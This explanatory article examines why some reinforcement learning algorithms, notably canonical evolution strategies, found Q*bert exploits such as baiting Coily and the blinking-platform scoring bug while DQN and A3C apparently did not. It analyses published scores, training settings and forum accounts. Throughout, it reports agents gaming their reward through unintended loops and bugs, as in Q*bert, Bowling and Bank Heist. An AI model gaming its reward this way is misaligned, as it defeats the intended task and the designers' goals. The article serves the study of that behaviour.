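# Game exploits that some reinforcement learning algorithms find and others miss

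## What is a game exploit, and how does a learning algorithm come across one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. Video games suit this method because they already keep score, and since the early 2010s researchers have trained agents on dozens of old console games. Occasionally an agent finds an exploit, which is a way of gaining reward that the designers of the game or the training environment did not intend.

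Some exploits rely on a bug in the game's or emulator's code, while others use only the rules as written. Because of how training works, one algorithm can find an exploit that another misses on the same game, and the same algorithm can find it in one training run and miss it in the next.

### The training loop and the Atari emulator

In all these methods, the agent receives an observation of the game, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, the number that training is meant to maximize. This repeats until the episode ends, usually because the game is over. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The policy is nearly always a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on, and there are often more than a million of them.

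Most of the documented cases come from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that wraps this loop around Stella, a program that emulates the console. The agent receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. The console draws 60 frames a second, and the emulator can run up to a hundred times faster. The interface has barely changed since. *AtariBench* (2026), in which models that read images and text play 20 of these games, still sends one action number and receives a screen image, a reward and flags that mark the end of the episode.

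Researchers put a layer of settings between the raw game and the agent, and several of these matter for exploits. Castro (2025) describes the usual ones in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. The software repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent decides 15 times a second. It stacks the last four processed images to make motion visible. It also starts each episode with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, because the console has no randomness and the same moves from the same start always produce the same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that an agent can therefore score well by memorizing one good sequence of actions. They recommended "sticky actions", a setting that at random moments repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An exploit that depends on exact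 timing should be easier to repeat with that setting off.

The score is the only part of the loop that reflects the designers' intentions, and it does so imperfectly. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximize its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would take to be the goal.

### Three things people call exploits

Some game exploits rely on a code bug, a programming mistake that happens to earn the agent points. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports that an evolution strategy, a method that mutates the agent's network, found such a bug in Q\*bert, a game of hopping between platforms. The bug made the platforms blink and gave the agent a large number of points.

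An exploit can be a legal strategy that nobody intended, which defeats the point of the game without relying on a bug. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing scored higher than their learning agents, because a player who never serves never loses a point.

A physics error occurs when a simulator's rules for force and contact differ from how real objects behave. The usual example is box surfing in a simulated hide-and-seek game, where agents rode across the arena on top of a box because the simulator let them push themselves along whether or not they touched the floor.

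### Where each algorithm gets its variety

An algorithm cannot learn from behaviour it never tries. Exploration means trying behaviour that the current policy would not choose, and the main families of exploration methods differ in where they put the randomness.

DQN, the deep Q-network, learns to predict the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction. It tries other actions by sometimes choosing at random. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acted entirely at random at first, and they lowered the share of random moves to one in ten over the first million frames and kept it there.

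A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) adjusts action probabilities directly and draws each move from them. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) added an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spread-out probabilities and so discourages the policy from settling too early. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and are likely to be in different parts of the game at any moment.

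Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also samples its moves from action probabilities and can use the same entropy bonus. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it to limit the size of each update, which affects how quickly its moves become less varied (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

Evolution strategies (ES) explore by adding random noise to the weights. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the algorithm plays a whole game with each noisy variant, then moves the weights towards the variants that scored best. A variant that does something odd does it consistently for the whole game. The noise does not guarantee varied play, though. On some Atari games it tended to produce policies that pressed one button whatever the screen showed, until Salimans and colleagues changed the network to react more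 strongly to small differences in the image. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues had already noted that an older evolutionary method, HyperNEAT, produced strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games.

### Four conditions for a reported exploit

An invented game can help show what has to happen for an algorithm to find an exploit. The game has two rooms and two buttons, left and right. The player starts in the left room beside a bell, and pressing left rings it for 1 point. Pressing right takes the player through a door into a corridor ten tiles long. On each tile, pressing right moves the player forward one tile, and pressing left sends the player back to the bell. In the right room, beyond the corridor, each press of right pulls a lever. The designer meant the lever to give 100 points only once, but forgot to make the game record that it had been pulled, so every pull gives 100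 points.

An episode lasts 50 moves. An agent that only rings the bell scores 50. The best play the designer intended, 38 rings followed by a walk to the lever, scores 138. An agent that heads straight for the lever gets there in 11 moves, pulls it 39 times and scores 3,900.

**The agent must reach the situation where the exploit is possible.** An agent that presses left or right with equal probability crosses the corridor once in 1,024 attempts, which is often enough. But the bell gives a reward immediately, so the agent soon learns to press left everywhere. A DQN agent that has settled on left but still makes one move in ten at random presses right with probability 0.05 on each tile, since half of its random moves are to the right. It crosses about once in ten trillion attempts. Mnih and colleagues described this feedback in 2013, noting that when moving left looks like the best action,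 most of the training data comes from the left-hand side.

Adding noise to the weights makes the far end easier to reach, because the corridor tiles look alike and a variant that favours right on one tile will probably favour it on the next. One lucky draw of noise can take the player all the way. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, tested almost the same game: a chain of positions with a reward of 0.001 next to the start and a reward of 1 at the far end. DQN with random actions failed completely once the chain was moderately long, while DQN with noisy weights kept solving it. They also cautioned that the chain is extremely simple, because the solution is always to go right. Noisy weights would lose much of their advantage if the corridor required a particular mixture of lefts and rights.

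**The rewards used in training must reflect the exploit's higher score.** Scores vary widely between Atari games, so the 2013 DQN counted every positive reward as 1 during training. As Castro notes, an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In the two-room game, pulling the lever then counts the same as ringing the bell. The exploit earns 39 in training reward per episode and the bell earns 50, so training steers the agent away from the exploit, even though the exploit's actual score is 78 times as high.

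Some researchers end training episodes when the agent loses a life, and an agent trained this way cannot learn a trick that involves sacrificing a life for a larger gain later. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a death for this reason, and they also kept the rewards at full size.

Many bugs give no reward. When Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) removed the usual limit on episode length in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, BattleZone consistently got stuck, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. This emulator bug isn't an exploit because it gives no reward, and reward-driven training doesn't steer an agent toward it.

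**The update must keep the behaviour.** One lucky episode changes the policy only a little. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and when the action turned out better than expected it stops rewarding increases beyond a set ratio, 1.2 in the setting that did best in the tests of Schulman and colleagues. Take an agent that presses right with probability 0.3 on each tile, and so crosses once in about 170,000 attempts. If one lucky crossing lifts that probability to 0.36 on every tile, the agent now crosses once in about 27,000. That is a sixfold gain, but the next batch of games will very likely contain no crossing at all, and the bell will be pulling the other way. (The limit is softer than it sounds. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive for a larger change without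 forbidding one.)

ES can also fail to learn an exploit it has found, because its update can depend on how the variants rank and not on how much they score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues played one game with each of 798 variants per step and averaged the noise added to the best 50, with weights that depend only on rank. The weight is proportional to log(50.5) minus the logarithm of the rank, so the top variant gets about 8 per cent of the total. If every other variant scored 50, one that scored 3,900 would therefore move the policy exactly as far as one that scored 51. Salimans and colleagues also rank scores, though with a different update, to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to fall early into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better policies exist. Ringing the bell is such a policy. But a variant's score is also an outlier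 when it first finds an exploit, so ranking limits the influence of that discovery too.

DQN stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it. The 2013 version kept the last million frames and was equally likely to sample any of them, so it would rarely learn from a single crossing and would eventually discard it.

A score alone may not reveal an exploit, so a person has to notice it. Suppose the finished policy uses the lever in one game out of 100 and rings the bell in the other 99. Its average score is 88.5, which looks like decent play without an exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified what their agents were doing by watching them play. Toromanoff and colleagues say that they discovered the emulator bugs by chance and that other games probably have some. A very high score doesn't prove that there was an exploit either. The PPO paper reported 2,311,815 points on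 Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues judged almost certainly wrong because nobody could reach that score in the 30 minutes of play allowed. They attributed it to a measurement mistake, not an exploit.

An exploit that fails any one of these conditions leaves the same trace in the literature, namely none.

### Runs, seeds, rollouts and budgets

Comparing how often algorithms find exploits requires counting training runs and evaluation rollouts, which are easy to confuse. A training run trains a policy once, from its starting weights to completion. The random seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, and runs that differ only in seed can end with different behaviour. An evaluation rollout is one game played by the finished policy to measure its score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs for each game and method, then played 30 rollouts with each final policy.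 The idle moves at the start of a rollout vary, so the same policy can score very differently from one rollout to the next.

The training budget is the amount of play a run is allowed, counted in frames, episodes or hours. Atari researchers mostly count frames, and 200 million is a common allowance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) converts that to 38.5 days of continuous play, and the 100 billion frames of one later system to 52.7 years. Machado and colleagues explain that counting episodes is less fair, because in many games better play makes episodes longer and so gives the stronger agent more practice. An exploit that keeps the game going would also give the agent more practice. Hours depend on the hardware. *Back to Basics* reports "5 hours" for ten hours on 400 processors, treating that as roughly equal to five hours on 800.

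Runs have become much faster. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) report in *JAXtari* that a PPO agent completes 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But they get that speed by rewriting the games, and a rewritten game contains the original's bugs only if the programmers copied them.

The discovery rate is the share of training runs, for a given algorithm and budget, that find a given exploit. If someone trains PPO on the two-room game with 20 different seeds and three of the runs learn to work the lever, the discovery rate is 15 per cent at that budget. A longer budget or another algorithm may give a very different rate. The rate counts runs, so a policy that works the lever in 12 of its 30 rollouts counts as one discovery. A run that learned to work the lever halfway through training and later stopped doing so counts as a miss if the experimenter checks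 only the final policy.

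## How did an evolution strategy find the Q*bert scoring bug, and how often?

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that ES could compete with standard reinforcement learning on Atari, using a version with several refinements. Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg came across the Q\*bert bug while testing whether those refinements mattered. They compared OpenAI's algorithm with a plain one from the 1970s, which they called canonical ES, on eight Atari games, including Q\*bert. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so they rewrote its algorithm with OpenAI's help. The two algorithms performed about equally. With the "5 hours" budget, canonical ES scored significantly better in 9 of 24 run-by-run comparisons, worse in 7, and tied in 8.

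### One step of canonical ES

The network has almost the same layout as DQN's and about 1.7 million weights. It outputs one number per joystick action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest number. Training starts from random weights. At each step, 798 noisy copies of the network play one game each. The algorithm then averages the noise from the 50 best copies, weighted by rank, and adds the result to the current network. A game ends when the agent has lost all its lives or after 25,000 decisions, which is 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes at normal speed.

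The noise is small. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a follow-up from the same university by Fuks, Awad and colleagues (2019), gives a standard deviation of 0.01 for the noise and 0.05 for the initial random weights. Versions of canonical ES normally adjust the size of the noise as they run. Chrabaszcz's team tried that and dropped it, because a run had time for at most a few thousand updates and the size barely changed. A thousand updates takes about 800,000 games, and Fuks and colleagues put one run at 4,000 processor hours.

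The rank-weight formula gives the best copy 8.2 per cent of the total weight, the second 6.8, the tenth 3.4 and the fiftieth 0.02. The top ten copies together get about half.

The best copy's share of the weight depends on how many copies the algorithm keeps, called the parent population size. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400. By the same formula, the best copy would get 28 per cent of the weight with 10 parents and only 1.5 per cent with 400, so a small parent population reacts much more strongly to a single discovery or a single fluke. The best size varied by game, but the team chose 50 for all of them, and the scores below come from that setting.

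### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI's algorithm uses all 798 results. It draws the noise in 399 mirrored pairs, adding each noise pattern to one copy's weights and subtracting it from its partner's. It converts every score into a rank between 0 and 1, and each pattern counts in proportion to the difference between the two partners' ranks. A copy that plays badly is therefore useful too, because its low score moves the network in the opposite direction.

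A lone discovery carries less weight under this scheme than in canonical ES. If one copy finds an exploit and ranks top while its partner ranks in the middle, their ranks differ by 0.5. If the other ranks fall at random, the average difference is about a third, so the discovery accounts for roughly 0.4 per cent of the total across 399 pairs, about a twentieth of its share in canonical ES. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's version also passes the combined result through an optimizer that can carry momentum between steps, and it shrinks all the network's weights slightly each time.

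The two teams also limited the length of training games differently, which matters for any exploit that earns points for as long as play continues. Salimans and colleagues changed the limit during training, giving the example of twice the average length, so that a few long games would not leave most of the processors idle. The Freiburg team kept the limit at 25,000 decisions throughout training for both algorithms. OpenAI had reported a Q\*bert score of 147.5 after one hour, whereas the Freiburg rewrite of the same algorithm scored between 1,250 and 8,275. In the July 2018 version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the fixed limit, which favours policies that do well in long games from the beginning.

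A moving limit would not rule out an endless scoring loop, because the limit grows as games get longer, but it would cut the first such loops short and lower their scores. Short games can also keep agents from finding sources of points. In the follow-up by Fuks and colleagues, agents trained on short games first and longer ones later. After two hours on Space Invaders, they had never encountered the mothership, a target worth many points that appears later in the game, and they struggled to learn to shoot it.

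### Baiting Coily

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Each cube changes colour when he lands on it, and he completes the round by changing them all while avoiding enemies. The most persistent enemy is Coily, who looks like a purple spring on the Atari.

Canonical ES learned two unintended ways to score in Q*bert. In one, baiting, the agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the round. It waits until the enemy Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it and dies, the agent scores the points for killing him, and the cycle repeats.

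The Freiburg team gave two explanations for this trick. In the first version of their paper, from February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump but earns enough points from the kill to gain an extra one, which would make the trick a profitable strategy within the rules. By July they had learned that it was a known bug. In the published version, they wrote that the game, for some unknown reason, does not count the jump as a lost life.

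The correction also affects which training settings would allow baiting. If the published account is right, ending each training game at the first lost life would not block it, because the game does not record a lost life.

Players had found baiting long before. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a hobbyist's list of oddities in the Atari version, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, carries no penalty. A player can use this to score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid. The Freiburg agent instead jumps off to the left of the left-hand block just below the top. A player called FujiSkunk described much the same trick in March 2018, in mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points*, and said that it worked every time.

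### The blinking platforms

The other exploit is the scoring bug. The agent completes the first round with a particular sequence of moves, but the game does not advance to the second. Instead, all the platforms start to blink. The agent hops about, apparently at random, and gains points rapidly until the game reaches its time limit, with a total close to a million.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, reports that the game's score counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over repeatedly during one of these games. The previous best score was around 24,000.

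In another forum thread, *ai beats qbert in all new way*, which LS650 opened in 2018, a viewer found it odd that the agent in the Freiburg team's video quickly lost three lives by jumping off the bottom row before finishing the round on its last life. The viewer took this as a reason to suspect the emulator. An agent whose training games ended at the first lost life would never have practised the rest of that sequence.

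### The scores

The table gives the Q\*bert results that Chrabaszcz and colleagues published. Each figure is the mean of one policy's 30 rollouts.

| Training run | Canonical ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 5 hours | OpenAI's ES, 1 hour | OpenAI's ES, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

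The runs are sorted separately in each column, so a row does not follow one run through time. The figures therefore don't show which of the three one-hour policies became the one that scored 263,242. But the worst canonical score after five hours is lower than the worst after one, so at least one run gained nothing from the extra training.

Only one score in the table is large enough to suggest the blinking-platform exploit. No one-hour policy has a mean above 8,275, so the exploit took hold during the last four hours of that five-hour run. Without that run, the algorithms look similar, with five-hour scores of 16,673 and 5,137 for canonical ES and 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 for OpenAI's.

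Canonical ES found the bug in one of three runs with the five-hour budget and in none of three with the one-hour budget. OpenAI's version found it in none of three runs at either budget. With so few runs, the true rates are very uncertain. The one find is also weak evidence that canonical ES's heavier weighting of the top copies helped, because if the two algorithms were equally likely to find the bug, a single find among the six five-hour runs would still come from canonical ES half the time.

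The rate also comes from a single parent size, 50. The team ran the canonical algorithm on Q\*bert three times at each of the other five sizes, for 15 more runs. They charted the mean scores but did not say in the text which of those runs, if any, used the bug. They also chose 50 after seeing the results for all six sizes. Choosing one value for eight games, not for Q\*bert alone, limits the resulting bias, but the rate could still overstate how often the algorithm finds the bug.

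Neither version of the paper gives a rate for baiting or ties it to a particular run. The 16,673 policy may have used it, since an endless loop could explain why that policy scored almost the same in every game. But a policy that played the first few rounds the same way each time would have equally steady scores.

### Eight games in thirty

The 263,242 is a mean with a standard deviation of 433,050, so a few games must have scored very high while most scored little. Chrabaszcz and colleagues confirm this pattern for the bug-finding policy in the February version, where 22 of its 30 rollouts scored low. According to the notes to a copy of the team's code, which the user liorfuks posted on GitHub in *meta_pop*, the bug appeared in 8 of 30 rollouts, and anyone who wants to see it should rerun the program until it appears.

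Neither source names the run that this policy came from. The arithmetic points to the one with the mean of 263,242. Suppose that 8 games all scored one high number and 22 all scored one low number. Only one pair of numbers then gives the reported mean and spread, about 981,000 for the high games and 2,100 for the low ones. The high figure agrees with "close to 1 million". (A slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 29 instead of 30, gives 969,000 and 6,500.)

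Counts other than eight fit badly. With nine high-scoring games, the other 21 would have to average less than zero. With seven, the other 23 would have to average about 24,000, as high as the best previously reported score. Linking the bug to this run is still an inference, because a policy trained with another parent size could also have triggered it in 8 of 30 games. But it would be quite a coincidence if this run had the same count and the same high score for a different reason.

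A finished policy makes no random choices, so its 30 rollouts differ only in the idle moves at the start. In most of the Q\*bert runs, these moves didn't affect the score. Every one-hour policy, and every five-hour policy from OpenAI's version, scored the same in all 30 games. The policy that averaged 16,673 had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, which is what 28 games at 16,675 and two at 16,650 would produce. For the policy that found the bug, a few frames of waiting made the difference between a score of about 2,000 and one near a million.

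If the low games did average 2,100, the policy played worse without the bug than any other five-hour policy in the table. This may be because the agent gives up all but its last life to set up the bug, as it does in the video, and has only one life left if the setup fails.

Training settled on such an unreliable policy because each copy plays only one game per step. A copy that triggers the bug a quarter of the time gets the same rank as one that always triggers it, provided it succeeds in that game. Once the network could trigger the bug in 8 games out of 30, about 200 of the 798 copies would have done so at each step if the noise neither helped nor hurt, more than enough to fill all 50 places. Reliability still helps, because a copy that succeeds more often is more likely to be among the 200, but the ranking from a single step doesn't show which of those copies are reliable.

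Policies like this were common in the study. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found high variance between starts in several games. Fuks and colleagues later described the canonical ES policies as brittle, giving the example of a Pong agent that can score well yet miss easy balls.

### Is the bug in the game?

Some players first suspected a problem with the researchers' emulator. One of them tried moving after the end of a round and couldn't. Then a player called gsampson35 reported in the mckafka99 thread that he had done it on his own console by following the agent's pattern, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. He could hop only around the bottom two rows. The published paper also notes that the bug has since worked on an original Atari console, so the bug is in the game, not the emulator.

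According to the Atari Compendium list, the bug requires exact timing. Repeating the agent's moves without the pause, on a real console or in the emulator, makes a red Coily appear, and the game continues to the next round as normal. With the pause, the glitched pyramid stays, and the player can climb higher on it by jumping whenever the cube under Q*bert is blue. If Q*bert jumps on the disc that remains at the lower left, normal play resumes. If he reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets. Because the bug depends on a short pause, it would be easy to miss from a slightly different start, which fits the 22 failures.

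It is less clear whether the bug was new. The published paper calls it previously unknown. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* claimed that no human player was believed to have found either trick, which is wrong about baiting. The only evidence that players had already seen the blinking platforms is recollections from after the news broke. One player remembered seeing this mode once on real hardware, but didn't know how he had triggered it. Another, FujiSkunk, remembered triggering it several times by tugging the joystick while the bonus was counting up at the end of a level, always with Coily on the board. Each time he fell off the pyramid before he could use it, and he doesn't think he ever noticed the extra points. If he remembers correctly, people had been triggering the bug for years without benefiting from it.

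Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, told his Twitter followers that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and that he didn't expect the arcade version to do the same. He also said he could not say much about a port, according to Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents it as surprising that even the original developers were unaware of the bug, while admitting that theirs was a different version of the game. That difference removes most of the surprise, because Davis had not written the Atari code, and his not knowing about an error in it doesn't show whether the people who wrote it knew.

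In July 2020, a member called ChildOfCv gave the most detailed explanation of the cause, in the thread that LS650 had opened. The console's memory holds a short list of horizontal positions, which the game uses to draw objects as they bounce down the rows of the pyramid. The next byte is the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a level. If an object somehow got into a seventh row, below the pyramid's six rows, the game would write its position over the timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end.

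ChildOfCv suspected that the object was Coily. Coily counts down through a series of animation states, picking his next square at state 7 and moving there at state 0. Some events, including the end of a level, reset the counter to a high number and freeze him for a while. If that happens just after he has picked a square, he passes state 7 again, picks another square beyond the first, and moves two squares at once. In the agent's pattern, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily directly above him. A double move from there would take Coily off the bottom of the pyramid and into the seventh row. He would stay there, off the screen, because the game has no height recorded for that row and so cannot calculate which way he should go.

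This agrees with FujiSkunk's memory that Coily was always on the board when the level ended, and with the absence of enemies in the video. It doesn't explain the pause. ChildOfCv called it just a theory, because he had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that would let him watch the console's memory.

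## Did DQN and A3C miss the Q*bert bug, and why might they?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents only with evolution strategies, so their study cannot show that DQN and A3C miss Q\*bert's blinking-platform bug. The evidence that these algorithms miss it is indirect. Other papers give Q\*bert scores for DQN, A3C and their successors, but the paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues appears to be the only published report of an agent using the bug.

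### What the published scores rule out

A game in which the agent uses the bug stands out because it ends near a million points. An agent that triggered the bug in one test game out of ten would average about 100,000 even if it scored nothing in the other nine.

The early agents scored far less. Mnih and colleagues' A3C paper lists a mean of 4,590 for DQN and means of 7,090 to 14,176 for four improved versions of it. A3C averaged 13,752 after one day of training, 15,149 after longer training, and 21,308 in a version whose network has a memory. Given these means, the best A3C agent could have reached a million points in at most about 2 in 100 games, and DQN in at most about 1 in 200.

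These are "human start" scores, meaning that each test game begins from a position in a person's recorded play. The blinking platforms appear at the end of the first round, after a particular sequence of moves, and a game that starts partway through may never allow those moves. A policy that had memorized the trick from the start of the game could therefore do badly on this test.

Fan gathered the scores of several later agents, along with their training settings.

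| Agent | What it is | Training frames | Q\*bert mean | Training episode ends at a lost life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | DQN with six improvements | 200 million | 33,818 | Yes |
| IMPALA | Actor-critic, spread over many machines | 200 million | 351,200 | Yes |
| LASER | Actor-critic that reuses stored play | 200 million | 21,450 | No |
| GDI-H3 | Adjusts which play it learns from | 200 million | 28,657 | No |
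| R2D2 | DQN descendant with a memory | 10 billion | 161,000 | No |
| Never Give Up | Adds a reward for novelty | 35 billion | 451,900 | No |
| Agent57 | Never Give Up with adaptive exploration | 100 billion | 580,328 | No |

Fan copied the scores from other papers and assumed default values for settings those papers did not mention. R2D2's score is the least certain, because several versions of the agent exist. Fan lists a score of 109,038 for R2D2 on the game Alien, while *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists 229,497.

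Four of these agents scored high enough to have used the bug in a good share of their games, but there are other ways to reach those scores, including baiting Coily. The human record on the Atari version is 2,400,000, according to Toromanoff and colleagues' list, so a million points doesn't require the blinking platforms.

The mean and spread of the Freiburg policy's scores were enough to pick out its eight high-scoring games, but the same arithmetic fails for later agents. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a faster-learning successor to Agent57, and reports 238,454 ± 272,387 on Q\*bert after a billion frames. If that spread is the standard deviation across the paper's six training runs, it could come from one run near 794,000 and five near 127,000, or from two near 590,000 and four near 63,000. Only the first pattern has a run close to the score the bug gives, and even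 there the other five runs scored well by some other means. Someone would have to watch the games to tell whether MEME used the bug.

The scores suggest that the finished DQN and A3C policies rarely or never used the bug in test games, but they don't rule out that the agents triggered it during training. An agent could set off the blinking platforms and fall off the pyramid before it benefited, as the forum member FujiSkunk remembered doing, and its average score wouldn't show it.

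Several features of DQN and A3C could still make them miss the bug. Nobody appears to have changed one of these features, trained the algorithm on Q\*bert, and looked for the bug. The explanations below are therefore conjectures, though some of the mechanisms have been tested on other games.

### Reward clipping

DQN and most agents built on it counted every positive reward as 1 during training, which is called reward clipping. This could hide the bug, depending on how the game awards the points. The bug yields a million points over 25,000 decisions, or about 40 per decision. If the game awards some points at nearly every decision, the clipped total is close to 25,000, far more than ordinary play could earn. If it awards them 1,000 at a time, the clipped total is only about 1,000, the same as an agent would get by scoring 25,000 points in ordinary steps of 25.

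The Freiburg team describes an agent that gains points quickly as it hops about, which sounds more like many small rewards than a few large ones. If so, reward clipping would leave the bug very attractive to an agent that had already triggered it.

Toromanoff and colleagues show that reward clipping also affects play in other games. In Bowling, their agents learned to avoid strikes and spares, because knocking the pins down one by one produces more separate rewards. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that bonuses reappear when the level changes, and collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The team saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. So deep reinforcement learning agents do find exploits, and clipping steers them towards those that give small, frequent rewards.

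Keeping rewards at full size encourages an agent to seek rarer, larger ones. In Space Invaders, the best Freiburg policy hit the mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent went for the item that makes it invincible and then waited where new enemies appear, collecting points for each one, though it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

*Agent57* (2020) describes an agent that compresses large totals instead of clipping each reward. The agent passes its prediction of future reward, x, through the function sign(x)·(√(|x|+1) − 1) + 0.001x, which turns a total of 25 points into about 4.1 and a million into about 2,000. This shrinks the ratio between them from 40,000 to roughly 500, but the larger total still gets the larger value, which clipping each reward does not guarantee.

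### Discounting

Most reinforcement learning agents value a reward less the later it comes, multiplying it by a discount factor for each decision before it arrives. DQN and A3C used a factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away keeps 37 per cent of its value and one 500 decisions away keeps less than 1 per cent. People therefore describe these agents as looking about 100 decisions ahead, which is under seven seconds of play at four frames per decision and 60 frames a second.

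Evolution strategies don't discount later rewards. They compare the total scores of whole games, so a point at the end counts as much as one at the start. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list this as an advantage of the method.

Suppose the blinking platforms give 39 points per decision, and some early move needed to set them up comes 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, before the points start. The 30 seconds is an invented figure. The table shows how much those points are worth to the agent when it makes that move, in a game of 25,000 decisions.

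| Discount factor | How far ahead it looks | Value of the payoff 30 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 decisions, 7 seconds | 42 points |
| 0.997 | 333 decisions, 22 seconds | 3,400 points |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 decisions, 11 minutes | 340,000 points |

Changing the colour of a cube in Q\*bert earns 25 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent would choose two such hops over a million-point loop. Agent57 trains with a range of discount factors between 0.99 and 0.9999 and chooses among them as it learns.

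Discounting is a weaker explanation than the table makes it look, because it applies only to moves made long before the payoff. The moves that matter most seem to come at the end of the round, when the agent pauses for a split second and then hops on. A discount of 0.99 barely reduces the payoff's value over such a short time. An agent that reached the end of the round in the right position by accident could still learn those last moves, but it couldn't learn to arrange that position half a minute in advance.

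### Lost lives and time limits

DQN and Rainbow ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so training didn't reward losing a life for a later gain. The Freiburg agent in the video throws away three lives before it triggers the bug, but those deaths may not be necessary. FujiSkunk doesn't mention sacrificing lives, and ChildOfCv explains the bug using only the positions of Q\*bert and Coily when the level ends.

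Agents that train across several lives can learn to lose them on purpose. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that one version of the Go-Explore agent, playing Montezuma's Revenge, learned to die to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The researchers ended its episodes at the first death. In Road Runner, a chase game, dying leads to reward more directly. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a score exploit, already known at the time, in which deep reinforcement learning agents die at a precise moment to repeat part of the first level, where they earn more than they can on the second. Much like the Freiburg agent's routine, this exploit requires losing a life and depends on timing, and ordinary deep reinforcement learning found it.

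IMPALA's score is hard to reconcile with the lost-life explanation. According to Fan, it ended training episodes at each lost life, yet it scored 351,200 on Q\*bert, while LASER and GDI-H3 trained across lives and scored under 30,000. Baiting could explain IMPALA's score only if the agent doesn't lose a life when it jumps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump, which would have ended IMPALA's training episode, but later wrote that the game does not count the loss. Nobody has published evidence that IMPALA baits Coily, and its score could also come from playing the game well.

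Time limits are an unlikely cause. DQN's successors are usually given 30 minutes, slightly more than the 28 minutes the Freiburg team allowed. A shorter limit would only reduce the points gained from the bug. Machado and colleagues recommend five minutes, and at roughly 590 points a second, a game of that length would still end above 150,000 unless the setup took most of a minute. When Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow under three limits, its mean score across games rose from 15 per cent of the human world record at five minutes to 17 per cent at thirty and 25 per cent with no limit.

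### Training budgets

The Freiburg runs trained on many more frames than DQN or Rainbow. The one-hour policies, whose scores showed no sign of the bug, had trained for up to a billion frames, five times Rainbow's 200 million. If evolution strategies needed more than a billion frames to find the bug, a DQN run that missed it in 200 million is little evidence about whether DQN could find it with longer training.

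However, an evolution strategy should need more frames than DQN to learn the same thing, so frame counts aren't an equal measure of practice for the two families. DQN learns from individual moves and reuses each stored move several times, while an evolution strategy learns only from the final score of each game.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* shows how much a Q\*bert score can depend on the number of training frames. Agent57 averaged 3,807 after a billion frames, worse than a beginner, and 437,607 after 90 billion. MEME went from 96,190 ± 17,377 at 200 million frames to 238,454 ± 272,387 at a billion. Its mean grew two and a half times but its spread grew almost sixteenfold, so some runs must have improved far more than others. Those runs may have found an exploit, or they may have learned to survive long enough to keep clearing rounds.

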